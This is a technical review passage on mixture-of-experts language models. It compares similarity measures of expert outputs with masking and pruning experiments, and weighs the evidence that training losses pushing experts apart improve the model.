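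A large sample gives a precise mean, but the mean may still not be typical of individual tokens. In *Where Prefill Expert Reduction Hurts MoE Models*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) reduced the number of experts that process the prompt but kept the usual number for the answer. Halving the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 3.38 points on 2,000 questions. Restoring all eight experts for just the last two of about 1,800 prompt tokens cut the drop to 1.06 points. An average over all the prompt tokens would hide how much those two matter. The damage was less concentrated when they measured the loss on the answer instead of F1, so the pattern also depends on which outcome is measured.

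A single expert can also dominate the result. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) studied pruning, the permanent deletion of experts to save memory. When they deleted the half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's routed experts that the router used least, the model collapsed unless they spared one particular expert, so they deleted 831 of the 1,664 instead of 832. Such "super experts" produce extreme values that the rest of the model depends on. Masking one by chance could make the curve rise sharply even if the other experts were highly redundant.

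Dai and colleagues report only the mean loss from their masking test, without error bars. Omi and colleagues give no error bars for PES either, though sampling error matters much less for that measure. A paired bootstrap, which Ali and colleagues used for their accuracy comparisons, would provide error bars. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times, recalculated the difference between two versions of the model each time, and reported the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results. For a masking test, it would be safer to resample whole documents than single tokens.

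### A different kind of text

A bootstrap cannot measure how results would change on a different kind of text. Ali and colleagues chose which experts to delete by scoring them on sample texts, then checked how much the choice depended on the sample. Switching to another domain changed the set of deleted experts 4 to 9 times as much as drawing a fresh sample of general text.

The apparent damage also depended on the test. With a quarter of the experts replaced by their average outputs, the models kept 92 to 97 per cent of their original accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but only 5 to 65 per cent of their score on school mathematics problems and 0 to 17 per cent on coding. Averaging the damage over general text could therefore hide the loss of experts that matter mainly for code.

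The published PES scores and the masking results are both averages over mixed text, and the text for the PES scores comes from a single web collection. PES may be steadier across domains than the choice of experts to prune, but one average isn't enough to tell.

### Layers, seeds and masking ratios

Omi and colleagues plotted PES for each layer of the larger model, but their table gives only the minimum, which doesn't show jumps in single layers. If eleven layers score 0.025 and one scores 0.3, the mean is 0.048, while the minimum and median are both 0.025.

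The minimum also tends to be lower in deeper models because it is taken over more layers, whereas a median would not depend on depth in this way. If layer scores are normally distributed around the same average, the lowest of 8 is typically 1.4 standard deviations below the average, the lowest of 12 is 1.6 below, and the lowest of 92 is about 2.5 below. Omi and colleagues' two models have 8 and 12 layers. The difference in depth doesn't affect their comparison of balancing methods, which holds depth constant, but it could explain some of the small fall in PES from the smaller model to the larger.

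He et al. report the mean and standard deviation of their similarity measure across pairs of experts at two layers. The standard deviation shows how much pairs differ within one trained model, not how much the average would change in another training run.

Neither Dai and colleagues nor Omi and colleagues report repeating their training runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Their results might change if they did, since routing patterns in the small arithmetic transformers described earlier varied widely over five runs. The minimum PES hardly changed across the three training runs with different strengths of the SimBal loss, which is indirect evidence that the PES result would hold with other seeds. There is no comparable evidence for the gap between the two masking curves in *DeepSeekMoE*.

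Dai and colleagues tested several masking ratios, whereas Su and colleagues barred only the top expert. Testing one ratio is not enough, because a difference that is small when few experts are removed can be much larger when many are. This happened in pruning tests when Ali and colleagues compared several ways for a layer to compensate for deleted experts, including re-routing. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, average accuracy ranged from 64.9 to 65.7 per cent across the main methods with a quarter of the experts deleted, but from 43.3 to 51.8 per cent with three quarters deleted.

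The treatment of gate values also matters. In two models trained without rescaling the selected gate values, Ali and colleagues re-routed tokens using either the substitutes' original gate values or larger ones, recalculated with a softmax over the remaining experts. Accuracy was 0.8 to 8.5 percentage points lower with the recalculated values. Larger gate values can therefore increase the damage, although the earlier worry about shrinkage might suggest they would reduce it. But these experiments deleted the same low-scoring experts for every token, whereas the masking test bars each token's top choices and can shrink the gate values much more. A masking study should report results with both original and recalculated gate values.

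The table compares the designs for a model with 12 layers, 32 experts per layer and 4 active per token. Masking one layer at a time is a useful compromise that requires 12 passes per ratio.

| Design | What runs | Cost in ordinary passes | What can change the result | Detail per layer | Detail per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PES | Every expert on every token | 4.9 | Text, seed, summary over layers | Yes | Yes, from each expert's mean similarity |
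| Masking curve, four ratios | Substitutes for the top experts, in all layers | 4 plus a baseline | Text, seed, ratio, gate values, rare tokens | No | No |
| Masking one layer at a time, four ratios | Substitutes for the top experts, in one layer | 48 plus a baseline | Same as above | Yes | No |
| Removing each expert | The model without one expert | 384 plus a baseline | Text, seed, rare tokens, re-routing or zero ablation | Yes | Yes |
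| Removing each pair in a layer | The model without two experts | 5,952 plus a baseline | Same as above | Yes | Yes, including which experts back each other up |

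## Do the two kinds of measurement agree?

No published study appears to have calculated PES and run the masking test on the same trained models. Omi and colleagues reported only PES, and Dai and colleagues reported only the loss under masking. If the methods agreed, then among models with equal loss, masking should do the most damage to the one with the lowest PES. Several studies offer indirect evidence by measuring some kind of similarity and some kind of damage in the same model, but their results are mixed. Experts that are very alike seem easier to remove, but low similarity is a poor sign that removing an expert will harm the model.

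### Overlapping inputs and useful experts

*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* comes closest to making both kinds of measurement in the same layers. However, it measures the geometry of the vectors that enter the router, before any expert has processed them. Its geometric results therefore show whether experts receive similar tokens rather than whether they produce similar outputs.

For each expert, the researchers collected the vectors of the tokens it received and found the 128 directions that best capture how these vectors vary. These directions span a subspace for each expert, and the researchers measured the distance between different experts' subspaces on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (at right angles). In layer 4 of OLMoE, the average distance was 0.838.

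To judge whether that distance is large, they compared it with the variation within a single expert's tokens. They took small neighbourhoods of similar tokens, found 128 directions for each, and measured how far these lay from the expert's overall directions. The average was 0.876. Their separation index is the distance between experts divided by this average, which here gives 0.957. An index well above 1 would mean that experts cover clearly separate regions. Across 18 layers in six models, it ranged from 0.776 to 1.060, so different experts were typically no further apart than a neighbourhood was from its own expert's overall directions.

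Their other geometric experiment tested whether experts that work together cover different parts of a token's vector. The subspaces of the router's first two choices for a token leave part of its vector unexplained. The researchers calculated what share of this remainder the third choice's subspace covers, and did the same for a rival, the highest-scored expert that the router left out. They repeated both calculations with other experts in place of the first two, which gives a two-by-two design.

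The router's choice had a smaller lead over the rival when combined with its actual partners than with other experts in all 39 combinations of layer and rank that the researchers tested in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. In DeepSeekMoE, the lead averaged 2.6 percentage points with the actual partners and 8.4 points with other experts. If the router chose complementary experts, the lead should be biggest with the actual partners. Instead, the experts it picks together evidently overlap a lot in what they contribute.

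The experts can still be useful together. The researchers kept the router's choices fixed, ran only the top-ranked expert in a layer, then added the others in order of rank. The loss fell measurably in 24 of 39 additions: 17 of 21 in OLMoE, all 3 in Mixtral and 4 of 15 in DeepSeekMoE. The other 15 results were inconclusive. In OLMoE's last layer, adding the second expert lowered the loss by 0.091, while adding the eighth lowered it by 0.003.

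Adding up these gains gives the total value of the lower-ranked experts in each layer:

| Model | Layer | Separation index | Fall in loss from all lower-ranked experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 4 | 0.957 | 0.022 |
| OLMoE | 8 | 0.944 | 0.025 |
| OLMoE | 16 (last) | 0.982 | 0.231 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 7 | 0.946 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 14 | 0.951 | 0.008 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 28 (last) | 1.008 | 0.025 |
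| Mixtral | 8 | 0.783 | 0.003 |
| Mixtral | 16 | 0.776 | 0.002 |
| Mixtral | 32 (last) | 0.861 | 0.005 |

The two kinds of measurement agree to some extent, as layers with a higher index tend to have more useful lower-ranked experts (rank correlation 0.65). But nine layers are too few to rule out chance, and depth could explain the pattern, because each model's last layer has its highest value in both columns. The index is also a poor guide to how much more useful the lower-ranked experts are in one layer than in another. In OLMoE, they are nine times as useful in the last layer as in layer 8, but the index is only 4 per cent higher.

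Receiving distinctive tokens does not make an expert necessary either. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) studies models that process both images and text. In Gemma-4, removing the 123 experts that specialise in images lowered the average score on five tests by 1.0 point, the same as removing 123 experts at random. Removing experts that process many image tokens but also process text lowered the score by 13.5 points.

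### Output similarity in the same layers

Lo and colleagues compared the outputs of experts in two of the models in the table, DeepSeekMoE and Mixtral. The outputs were much more similar in DeepSeekMoE's last layer than in its earlier ones, and similarity often exceeded 0.8 in Mixtral's last two layers.

Extra experts help most in the last layer of both models, which is the opposite of what one would expect from PES if similar outputs meant redundant experts. The lower-ranked experts in DeepSeekMoE's last layer reduce the loss by 0.025, compared with 0.002 and 0.008 in the two earlier layers. Mixtral's second expert reduces it by 0.005 in the last layer and by 0.003 and 0.002 earlier. This is probably the nearest available comparison between output similarity and loss.

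However, the last layer's output goes almost straight into the next-token prediction, so no later layer can compensate for a missing expert. The comparison also covers only three layers per model, and it measures the gain from adding experts rather than the damage from masking them. It gives reason to doubt that similarity indicates which layers have surplus experts, but it is not evidence that similarity makes experts more useful.

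Two experts with similar outputs can each matter because their outputs can differ in important ways even when the cosine between them is high. At a cosine of 0.8, the part of one output at right angles to the other is still 60 per cent of that output's length. Suppose the part that the two experts share makes every French city more likely as the next word, and the part that differs favours Paris over Lyon. The loss could depend mainly on the part that differs.

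### Different outputs with little effect on loss

The reverse also occurs in DeepSeekMoE, which seems to work fairly well with far fewer experts even though most of its experts have nearly unrelated outputs. *MoE Lens* reports that perplexity rose by only 5 per cent when the model used one routed expert per token instead of six. It also reports a cosine similarity of up to 0.95 between the residual stream with only the top expert's output added and the residual stream with all six outputs added.

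One expert gives nearly the same vector as six and nearly the same predictions, but this may not mean that similarity and loss agree. Both vectors contain the same residual stream, which makes them more alike whatever the experts do. Suppose the single expert's contribution and the combined contribution of all six have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other and to the residual stream. If the residual stream is 4.4 times as long as either contribution, the cosine similarity between the two vectors is still 0.95. The high similarity may therefore show only that a single layer changes the residual stream very little.

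The 5 per cent figure is also uncertain. The paper plots normalised log perplexity, and a 5 per cent rise in the logarithm would be a bigger rise in perplexity itself. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, the lower-ranked experts in DeepSeekMoE reduced log perplexity by an average of 0.012 per layer across the three layers tested. If that held for all 27 mixture-of-experts layers and the effects added up, running only the top expert would raise perplexity by about 37 per cent. The same study still supports the broader claim that the top expert dominates, because replacing it did more damage in all three layers than replacing the other five together.

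A model can also do without some experts because the router gives them little weight, as with image tokens. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *FastMMoE*, studied InternVL3.5, a model for images and text that is built on Qwen3-30B-A3B and uses 8 of 128 experts per token. When they halved the number of active experts for image tokens from the second layer onwards, the model kept about 99.2 per cent of its average benchmark score. They report that dropping these experts hardly changed the length of the layer's combined output and changed its direction only slightly.

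A small turn can occur even when the experts' outputs differ. Dropping four of eight equally weighted outputs at right angles to one another would turn their sum by 45 degrees. The turn is much smaller if the dropped experts have low gate values, and Xia and colleagues dropped the experts with the lowest values. The average score on four benchmarks was 80.7 with all eight experts, 80.0 with only the four highest-weighted and 74.2 with only the four lowest-weighted, so gate values helped identify which experts could be removed with little loss.

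Halving the experts for text tokens also lowered scores on the same benchmarks by 2.7 points, compared with 0.7 for image tokens. A single masking curve averaged over both kinds of token would not show this difference.

### From one expert's output to the layer's

The two kinds of measurement disagree partly because removing an expert changes the layer's weighted sum by an amount that depends on gate values and the lengths of the output vectors, neither of which affects cosine similarity.

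Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, derive the change for a layer whose gate values sum to 1. If $y$ is the layer's weighted sum and the remaining gate values are rescaled after expert $i$ is gone, the sum moves by

$$\delta_i = \frac{g_i}{1-g_i}\,\lVert f_i - y \rVert.$$

An expert is therefore easy to remove if its gate value is small or if its output is close to the weighted sum in both length and direction.

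They illustrate this with three experts that have equal gate values and output the single numbers 8, 3 and 10. The layer's output is their average, 7. Removing the first expert changes it to 6.5, removing the second to 9, and removing the third to 5.5. All three outputs are positive, so every cosine is 1 and PES would indicate complete redundancy. But removing the second expert changes the layer's output by 2, four times as much as removing the first.

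If the third output is −10 instead, the average is 1/3. Removing the first expert moves the output by 3.83, and removing the second moves it by 1.33. These two experts have a cosine of 1 with each other and −1 with the third, so cosine similarity cannot show which of them is easier to remove.

When output lengths and gate values are equal, similarity affects how much the layer's output changes when an expert is disabled. Suppose a layer uses four experts with equal gate values and equally long outputs, and every pair of outputs has the same cosine. The table shows the size of the change in the layer's output as a share of its original length. In the last column, a substitute with the same output length, gate value and cosines replaces the disabled expert.

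| Cosine between each pair | Change if one expert is removed | Change if a substitute replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 32% |
| 0.0255 | 55% | 67% |
| 0.0044 | 57% | 70% |
| 0 | 58% | 71% |

The change in the layer's output is about six times as large at a cosine of 0 as at 0.9, so the two kinds of measurement should agree when some experts are nearly identical. They should hardly agree at all on much smaller differences in similarity. In Omi and colleagues' smaller model, for example, the minimum PES is 0.0255 without SimBal and 0.0044 with it. With that sixfold drop in PES, the change in the layer's output grows by only 4 per cent, so a masking test might barely detect the difference, even if PES described the active experts perfectly.

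The last column also shows that a substitute whose output is unrelated to the missing expert's changes the layer's output more than letting the remaining experts take over the missing expert's weight.

In trained models, gate values and output lengths seem to account for most of the change in a layer's output when an expert is removed. In *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated this change for each expert, including the effect of the router picking a replacement. They compared it with a simpler score, the expert's gate value times its output length, summed over all the tokens it receives. When they used each score to choose a quarter or half of the experts for deletion in four models, the two choices mostly overlapped by about 95 per cent or more, and never by less than roughly 85 per cent. Some of this agreement is automatic, because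 both scores are higher for experts that receive more tokens.

The direction of an expert's output still adds useful information. On two models, pruning with Song and Zheng's score, which uses the full output vectors, gave results 2.1 to 5.6 points higher, averaged over nine tasks, than pruning with a score based on gate values and lengths. But a more exact calculation of the local change did not always help. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, adding the factor $1/(1-g_i)$ made the pruned model's predictions drift further from the original's, by 7.1 per cent with a quarter of the experts removed and 11.8 per cent with half removed. The effects of removing many experts at once do not follow from the effects of removing each one alone.

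The normalisation step before the next block also matters, because it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Li and Xu (2026) point out in *FN-Prune* that this largely cancels any contribution that points along the residual stream. Suppose the residual stream is $(10, 0)$ after an expert has added $(2, 0)$. Removing the expert leaves $(8, 0)$, which is the same vector as before once normalised. If the expert had instead added $(0, 2)$ to reach $(10, 0)$, removing it would leave $(10, -2)$, turning the vector by about 11 degrees. The two contributions are equally long, but only the second affects what the next block reads.

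Li and Xu scored experts by the change after normalisation and deleted the lowest-scoring half of OLMoE's experts. Perplexity was 32.5, compared with 49.1 when they deleted the least-used half. Their score also reflects how often the model uses an expert and how large its output is, so normalisation may not explain the whole gain. Still, PES cannot detect the effect of normalisation, because it compares experts only with one another, not with the residual stream.

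### From the layer's output to the loss

A large change in a layer's output need not cause a large rise in loss. *From Observation to Intervention* examines the relationship between the two in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The researchers removed one active expert at one token position without replacing it. They recorded the displacement, which is the length of the change in the layer's output, and the change in loss at that position.

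Their main test covered four statistics that people use to choose experts for pruning: how often the router picks an expert, its average output length, its average gate value when active, and how much its activation varies. They tested each statistic on five layers per model, which gave 60 combinations of statistic, model and layer, and used 200 token positions for each combination. At every position they removed the active expert with the highest value, then restored it and removed the one with the lowest. If the statistic were a good guide, removing the expert with the highest value should do more harm.

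None of the 60 combinations passed both of the study's statistical tests after correction for the number of comparisons. For example, an expert that usually has a long output was not reliably more important for a given token. This does not contradict Liu and colleagues, who predicted the change in a layer's output over many tokens, not the change in loss at a single token.

The researchers also ranked experts by their gate value at the given token. In OLMoE's last layer, removing the expert with the largest gate value did more harm, with an effect of 0.231 standard deviations. They cite this as evidence that their test could have detected an effect in the other cases. But the contrast with those cases is weaker than it looks, because this result passed only one of the two tests at the corrected threshold. Activation variability in Qwen's last layer had an effect of 0.222 and also passed only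 one test, which led the researchers to dismiss it as noise. The data are consistent with weak effects in both cases.

In OLMoE, they also removed a token's experts one after another, starting with the expert that had the largest gate value. The table shows the average rise in loss at four of the six layers tested, with each average taken over 500 token positions. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 15 is the last.

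| Layer | 1 expert removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

In the early and middle layers, the model does almost as well with one of its eight active experts as with all of them. Only the last layer depends heavily on the other seven, and mainly for a minority of tokens. When seven experts were removed from that layer, the worst-affected 5 per cent of positions each lost at least 2.63, compared with a threshold of at most 0.71 for the worst-affected 5 per cent in the other layers.

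Displacement and loss both grow with depth, but at different rates. Removing one expert moved the layer's output by 0.0041 on average in OLMoE's first layer and by 0.1697 in its last, a 41-fold increase. The loss from removing the top expert grew only about ninefold. The residual stream's norm usually grows with depth too, so the displacement may grow by much less than 41-fold once the next normalisation step has rescaled it.

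In Qwen1.5-MoE, displacement grew by a similar factor, about 38, but the expert with the largest gate value was not clearly more important in the last layer. The researchers conclude that larger displacement alone does not produce OLMoE's pattern. Their evidence for Qwen is indirect, because they removed experts one after another only in OLMoE.

In Qwen, however, experts that displaced the layer's output more also tended to have more effect on the model's final scores for the next token, from layer 6 onwards. The rank correlations were between 0.28 and 0.39, so displacement accounted for roughly 8 to 16 per cent of the variation in rank. Displacement includes an expert's gate value and output length, so a measure based on direction alone would probably do no better.

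### Similar experts that were easier to prune

The best evidence that the two kinds of measurement agree comes from a comparison of Mixtral with Phi-3.5-MoE, which uses 2 of 16 experts per token. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *SlimMoE* that deleting whole experts damaged Phi-3.5-MoE more than earlier papers had reported for Mixtral. They suspected that Mixtral's experts were more alike.

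To check, they picked two experts at random from each model and matched every neuron in the first expert to the neuron in the second with the most similar weights. The matches were much closer in Mixtral, and matching neurons tended to be in the same position in both experts. This fits Lo and colleagues' suspicion that Mixtral's experts began as copies of one network.

Other results for Phi-3.5-MoE support this. When the researchers removed half of the expert parameters by deleting whole experts, the model's benchmark score was 53.4 with the better of two selection methods. When they instead trimmed neurons from every expert, the score was 63.8, which suggests that each expert contributed something of its own. Merging experts gave only 38.5, as one might expect if the experts had little in common.

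The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The evidence covers only two models and one pair of experts from each, and the pruning results for Mixtral come from other papers with different methods. The comparison also uses weights, which can be misleading because experts with very different weights can produce similar outputs, as in Grok-1. In Mixtral, however, Lo and colleagues found that the outputs were similar too. Mixtral's experts may simply be similar enough for the two kinds of measurement to agree, as in the first rows of the table for four equal experts.

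### A direct test

The models that Omi and colleagues trained would suit a direct test, because the two models in each pair have the same architecture, size and training data. Running the masking test on both would show whether the one with the lower PES loses more performance. A null result would be hard to interpret, because the arithmetic predicts a difference of only about 4 per cent in how far a layer's output moves.

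Comparing experts within one layer would be more informative because it removes the effect of depth, which complicates nearly all the evidence so far. A researcher could calculate each expert's average similarity to the others and the rise in loss when the router has to replace it. The analysis would also need to account for how often the router picks each expert, and for the expert's gate value and output length. If replacing less similar experts still raised the loss more, PES would contain information about irreplaceability that simpler statistics don't.

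## Does training experts to differ improve the model?

If experts are useful because their outputs differ, pushing those outputs further apart during training should improve the model's predictions. Several groups have tried this, and most report lower perplexity or better benchmark scores. But their methods also change the router's behaviour, and in the one study with separate figures for each part of the method, the routing part produced most of the gain.

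### Penalties on similar experts

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, add two terms to the training loss. Their intra-layer loss acts on the hidden vector $z_i$ inside each expert, which the expert's last matrix turns into its output. For each token and layer, it adds up the squared cosines between the hidden vectors of co-active experts:

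$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{intra}} = \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(z_i, z_j)^2$$

If two experts have the same hidden vector for a token, one expert with their last matrices combined could replace both. Experts with similar hidden vectors also learn similarly. For a single token, the gradient for an expert's last matrix is the product of its hidden vector, its gate value and a vector shared by all active experts. The cosine similarity between two experts' gradients for this matrix therefore equals the cosine similarity between their hidden vectors.

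Their cross-layer loss acts on the router's scores. If $s_i$ are a token's scores in one layer and $s'_j$ its scores in the next, the loss for that pair of layers is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{cross}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \in \text{top } K} s_i \, s'_j$$

The loss is meant to make tokens follow steady paths, such as expert 3 in layer 7 and then expert 5 in layer 8. But the formula doesn't link particular experts in one layer to particular experts in the next. The scores $s_i$ add up to 1, and the top $K$ experts in the next layer are the same for every $i$, so the double sum is the total of the top $K$ scores in the next layer. If those scores are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and $K = 2$, the loss is −0.8 whatever the scores in the previous layer were. As written, it only rewards routers for concentrating their scores on a few experts. Hu and colleagues also mention storing statistics on transitions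 between experts, so their code may do more than the formula.

They tested the two terms separately in models with 1.1 billion parameters, 64 experts per layer and 4 active per token, trained on 30 billion tokens. One version had ordinary layers, and the other had a shared expert and the bias method of load balancing. The table gives perplexities. The z-loss is an older term that keeps the router's raw scores small and does not use the experts' outputs.

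| Added to load balancing | Ordinary layers | With a shared expert |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.50 | 12.33 |
| Intra-layer loss | 12.44 | 12.29 |
| Cross-layer loss | 12.33 | 12.22 |
| Both losses | 12.27 | 12.16 |
| z-loss | 12.33 | 12.07 |
| z-loss and cross-layer loss | 12.21 | 12.00 |
| z-loss and both losses | 12.17 | 11.99 |

In the ordinary model, the penalty on similar experts lowers the prediction loss by 0.005 and the cross-layer loss lowers it by 0.014. The z-loss works as well as the cross-layer loss. When the other two terms are already used, adding the intra-layer loss lowers perplexity by a further 0.04 in the ordinary model and 0.01 in the other model. The standard deviation of perplexity over three training runs was 0.01 to 0.02, so the 0.01 gain could be due to chance.

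Hu and colleagues also varied the weight of each loss while keeping the other weight at its default. The first row of this table comes from the separate tests above.

| Weight, relative to default | Varying the intra-layer loss | Varying the cross-layer loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.33 | 12.44 |
| 0.2 to 0.25 | 12.32 | 12.41 |
| 0.5 | 12.30 | 12.35 |
| 1 | 12.27 | 12.27 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 12.29 | 12.30 |

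As the weight on the intra-layer loss increases, perplexity falls steadily up to the default weight and then rises slightly. This is fairly good evidence that the loss helps, although its total effect is only 0.06. The two losses together also lowered perplexity in models with 7 billion parameters, from 9.68 to 9.48 with ordinary layers and from 9.56 to 9.47 with a shared expert.

Kim's penalty on overlap between the experts' weights increased that overlap instead of reducing it. At the strongest setting, the weights overlapped about five times as much as without the penalty, while the overlap between outputs hardly changed. Over five training runs on children's stories, a mild penalty changed the average perplexity from 5.94 to 6.00, well within the variation between runs. The experts' outputs never became more different, so this experiment doesn't show whether greater diversity would have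 helped.

### Where the figure of 23.79 per cent comes from

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, report much larger gains from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of a task. Their orthogonality loss penalises the part of one active expert's output that lies along another's. For outputs $f_i$ and $f_j$, the penalty is approximately

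$$\lVert f_i \rVert^2 \cos(f_i, f_j)^2$$

A second term, the variance loss, trains the router to give each expert high scores on some tokens and low scores on others. The training objective still includes the ordinary load-balancing loss.

The researchers fine-tuned three models with about 16 billion parameters each: DeepSeekMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, with 6,000 examples for each of 11 benchmarks. The abstract gives an improvement of "up to 23.79%" over fine-tuning with only the load-balancing loss, but 23.79 per cent is the average of the 33 relative gains calculated from the published scores, one for each model and benchmark. The largest single gain is 123 per cent, on school mathematics problems, where DeepSeekMoE's score rose from 15.7 to 35.0.

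Averaging relative gains gives a lot of influence to benchmarks with low starting scores. The average score rose from 34.5 to 40.4, or 5.8 points. ST-MoE, the best of the four comparison methods, averaged 36.5, and the 3.9-point advantage over it is still substantial for a change in the training loss.

It is less clear that diversity caused the improvement. In a separate comparison, Guo and colleagues found that adding either of their two losses worked better than using the load-balancing loss alone, but so did removing every extra loss, including the load-balancing one. Part of the benefit may therefore come from counteracting the load-balancing loss. The same doubt applies to SimBal, since Omi and colleagues also saw most of its perplexity gain when they switched to the bias method.

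Hu and colleagues tested the orthogonality and variance losses together and got mixed results. Fine-tuning with them raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 0.9 points in DeepSeekMoE, 0.8 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1.5 in Ling-mini-2.0. But when they trained models of three sizes from scratch, the same losses made perplexity worse in all of them, raising it from 12.50 to 12.71 in the 1.1-billion-parameter model. They blame the variance loss, which can push router scores to extremes. Since they did not test the orthogonality loss alone, their results don't show whether it helped or hurt. They were also testing these losses as a rival to their own method, and may not have found the best settings for them.

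### Changing which experts run

*GatePro* pairs each expert with the one whose router vector is most similar. If an expert scores lower than its partner on a token, the method subtracts a penalty from its score before the router picks the top $K$. This is meant to stop similar experts from running together, and it requires no extra loss term. The paper describes the penalty as large enough to eliminate the lower-scoring expert but gives its typical size as $10^{-4}$, which would matter only when scores are almost tied, so the exponent may be a misprint.

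The gains are small but appear in several models. After a further stage of training, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 51.92 to 52.55 in a model with 7 billion parameters and from 63.95 to 64.88 in one with 13 billion. In a version of OLMoE trained on 400 billion tokens, the average on five benchmarks rose from 61.8 to 62.5.

These gains might come from using more experts early in training. In layer 14 of the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of experts receiving no tokens fell from 128 to 20 in about 1,500 steps with GatePro, compared with 3,000 without it. Using more experts sooner could help even if no two experts became more different. In a model with 256 experts per layer, turning GatePro off for the last 100 billion of 500 billion training tokens made little difference to the score on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions (30.0, compared with 30.1 when GatePro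 stayed on). GatePro evidently doesn't have to stay on throughout training, although the experts may already have diverged by the time it was turned off.

Lv and colleagues used a loss with a parameter, $\alpha$, that controls how much the experts specialise. They feed each expert's router vector, with a little noise, into every expert and measure the length of the resulting hidden vector. If $M_{ij}$ is the response of expert $j$ to the router vector of expert $i$, the loss penalises $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$ whenever they exceed $\alpha M_{ii}$. To avoid the penalty at $\alpha = 1$, each expert must respond to its own router vector at least as strongly as the other experts do, and at least as strongly as it responds to theirs. Lower values of $\alpha$ require a wider gap.

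In a model with 15 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, this loss raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.5 to 64.6. The default setting is $\alpha = 1$, the mildest version. Tests with values from 0.4 to 1 showed a trade-off between specialisation and performance, so forcing experts further apart isn't always better. But this loss controls how strongly experts respond, not the directions of their outputs, and the best amount of variation in direction could be different.

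### Less redundancy, higher loss

*Meta Expert* reports a case in which redundancy fell and the model got worse. Its models contain Meta Experts, which several layers share, and Local Experts, which belong to a single layer. The total number of experts stays fixed, and eight are always active per token.

To measure redundancy, the researchers run the experts on the same sample of tokens. The outputs of expert $i$ form a matrix $Y_i$ with one row per token, and they subtract the expert's mean output from every row. This removes any constant offset, which PES leaves in. They then compare experts by linear centred kernel alignment, whose usual formula is

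$$K_{ij} = \frac{\langle Y_i Y_i^\top,\; Y_j Y_j^\top \rangle}{\lVert Y_i Y_i^\top \rVert_F \, \lVert Y_j Y_j^\top \rVert_F}$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Each entry of $Y_i Y_i^\top$ is the dot product of the expert's outputs for two tokens. Two experts are therefore alike if they respond to the same tokens in similar ways, even when their outputs point in different directions.

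The paper rejects raw cosine similarity because it shrinks towards zero in high dimensions, as it did in Omi and colleagues' models. The researchers also wanted a measure that needs no similarity threshold and can be used to compare models with different numbers of experts and layers.

However, the formula printed in the paper uses $Y_i^\top Y_i$ instead of $Y_i Y_i^\top$, which gives a different measure. Suppose that, for two tokens, one expert outputs $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and another outputs $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Linear kernel alignment between them is 1, because each expert gives the two tokens opposite outputs. The printed formula gives 0, because the two experts' outputs are perpendicular. If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, their measure is affected by rotation, contrary to the paper's claim, and would miss experts that write the same information into separate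 blocks.

The last step summarises all the pairwise values in one number. The matrix $K$ has one eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ for each of the $E$ experts, and the eigenvalues are more unequal when the experts overlap more. The redundancy score is their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i,j} |\lambda_i - \lambda_j|}{2E \sum_i \lambda_i}$$

The score is 0 if all the eigenvalues are equal. If $k$ of them are equal and the rest are zero, it is $1 - k/E$. For the layer made of sixteen pairs of twins, with no similarity between pairs, sixteen eigenvalues are 2 and sixteen are 0. The score is therefore 0.5, which matches the fraction of experts that are redundant. PES for this layer is only 0.032.

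In a pilot experiment with models of about 2 billion parameters, the researchers varied how many of the eight active experts were Local Experts. Activating more of them lowered redundancy but raised the prediction loss. The paper suggests that Local Experts become redundant because they get too little training, since each one runs in only one layer. Activating them more often would then make them more distinct, but would leave fewer Meta Experts active for each token.

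Splitting the Meta Experts into two groups, used by alternate layers, slightly improved the loss even though it increased redundancy. The paper leaves the reason open.

Redundancy and loss fell together when Meta Experts made up a larger share of all the experts. Less redundancy may therefore often accompany a better model, but it doesn't guarantee one. These experiments changed the architecture rather than penalising similarity, so they also changed how much training each expert received. They are evidence against choosing a design by redundancy alone, but they don't show that diversity is useless.

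### Why a gain doesn't identify its cause

A loss on the experts' outputs also changes the router. Guo and colleagues show that the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to an expert's gate value depends on that expert's output. Changing the output therefore changes the router's training and which tokens it sends to the expert, which changes the expert again. Guo and colleagues see this as an advantage, because more distinct experts should make routing more decisive. But better routing could then account for the gain even if diverse outputs have no direct benefit.

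Load balance is a less likely explanation for the results of Hu and colleagues, whose balancing loss was nearly the same with and without their new loss terms. Routing was steadier with the new terms. Early in training, 49.0 per cent of tokens kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 47.5 per cent without them. Extra loss terms can also make training more stable. The z-loss improved perplexity at least as much as the cross-layer loss, although it does not train experts to differ.

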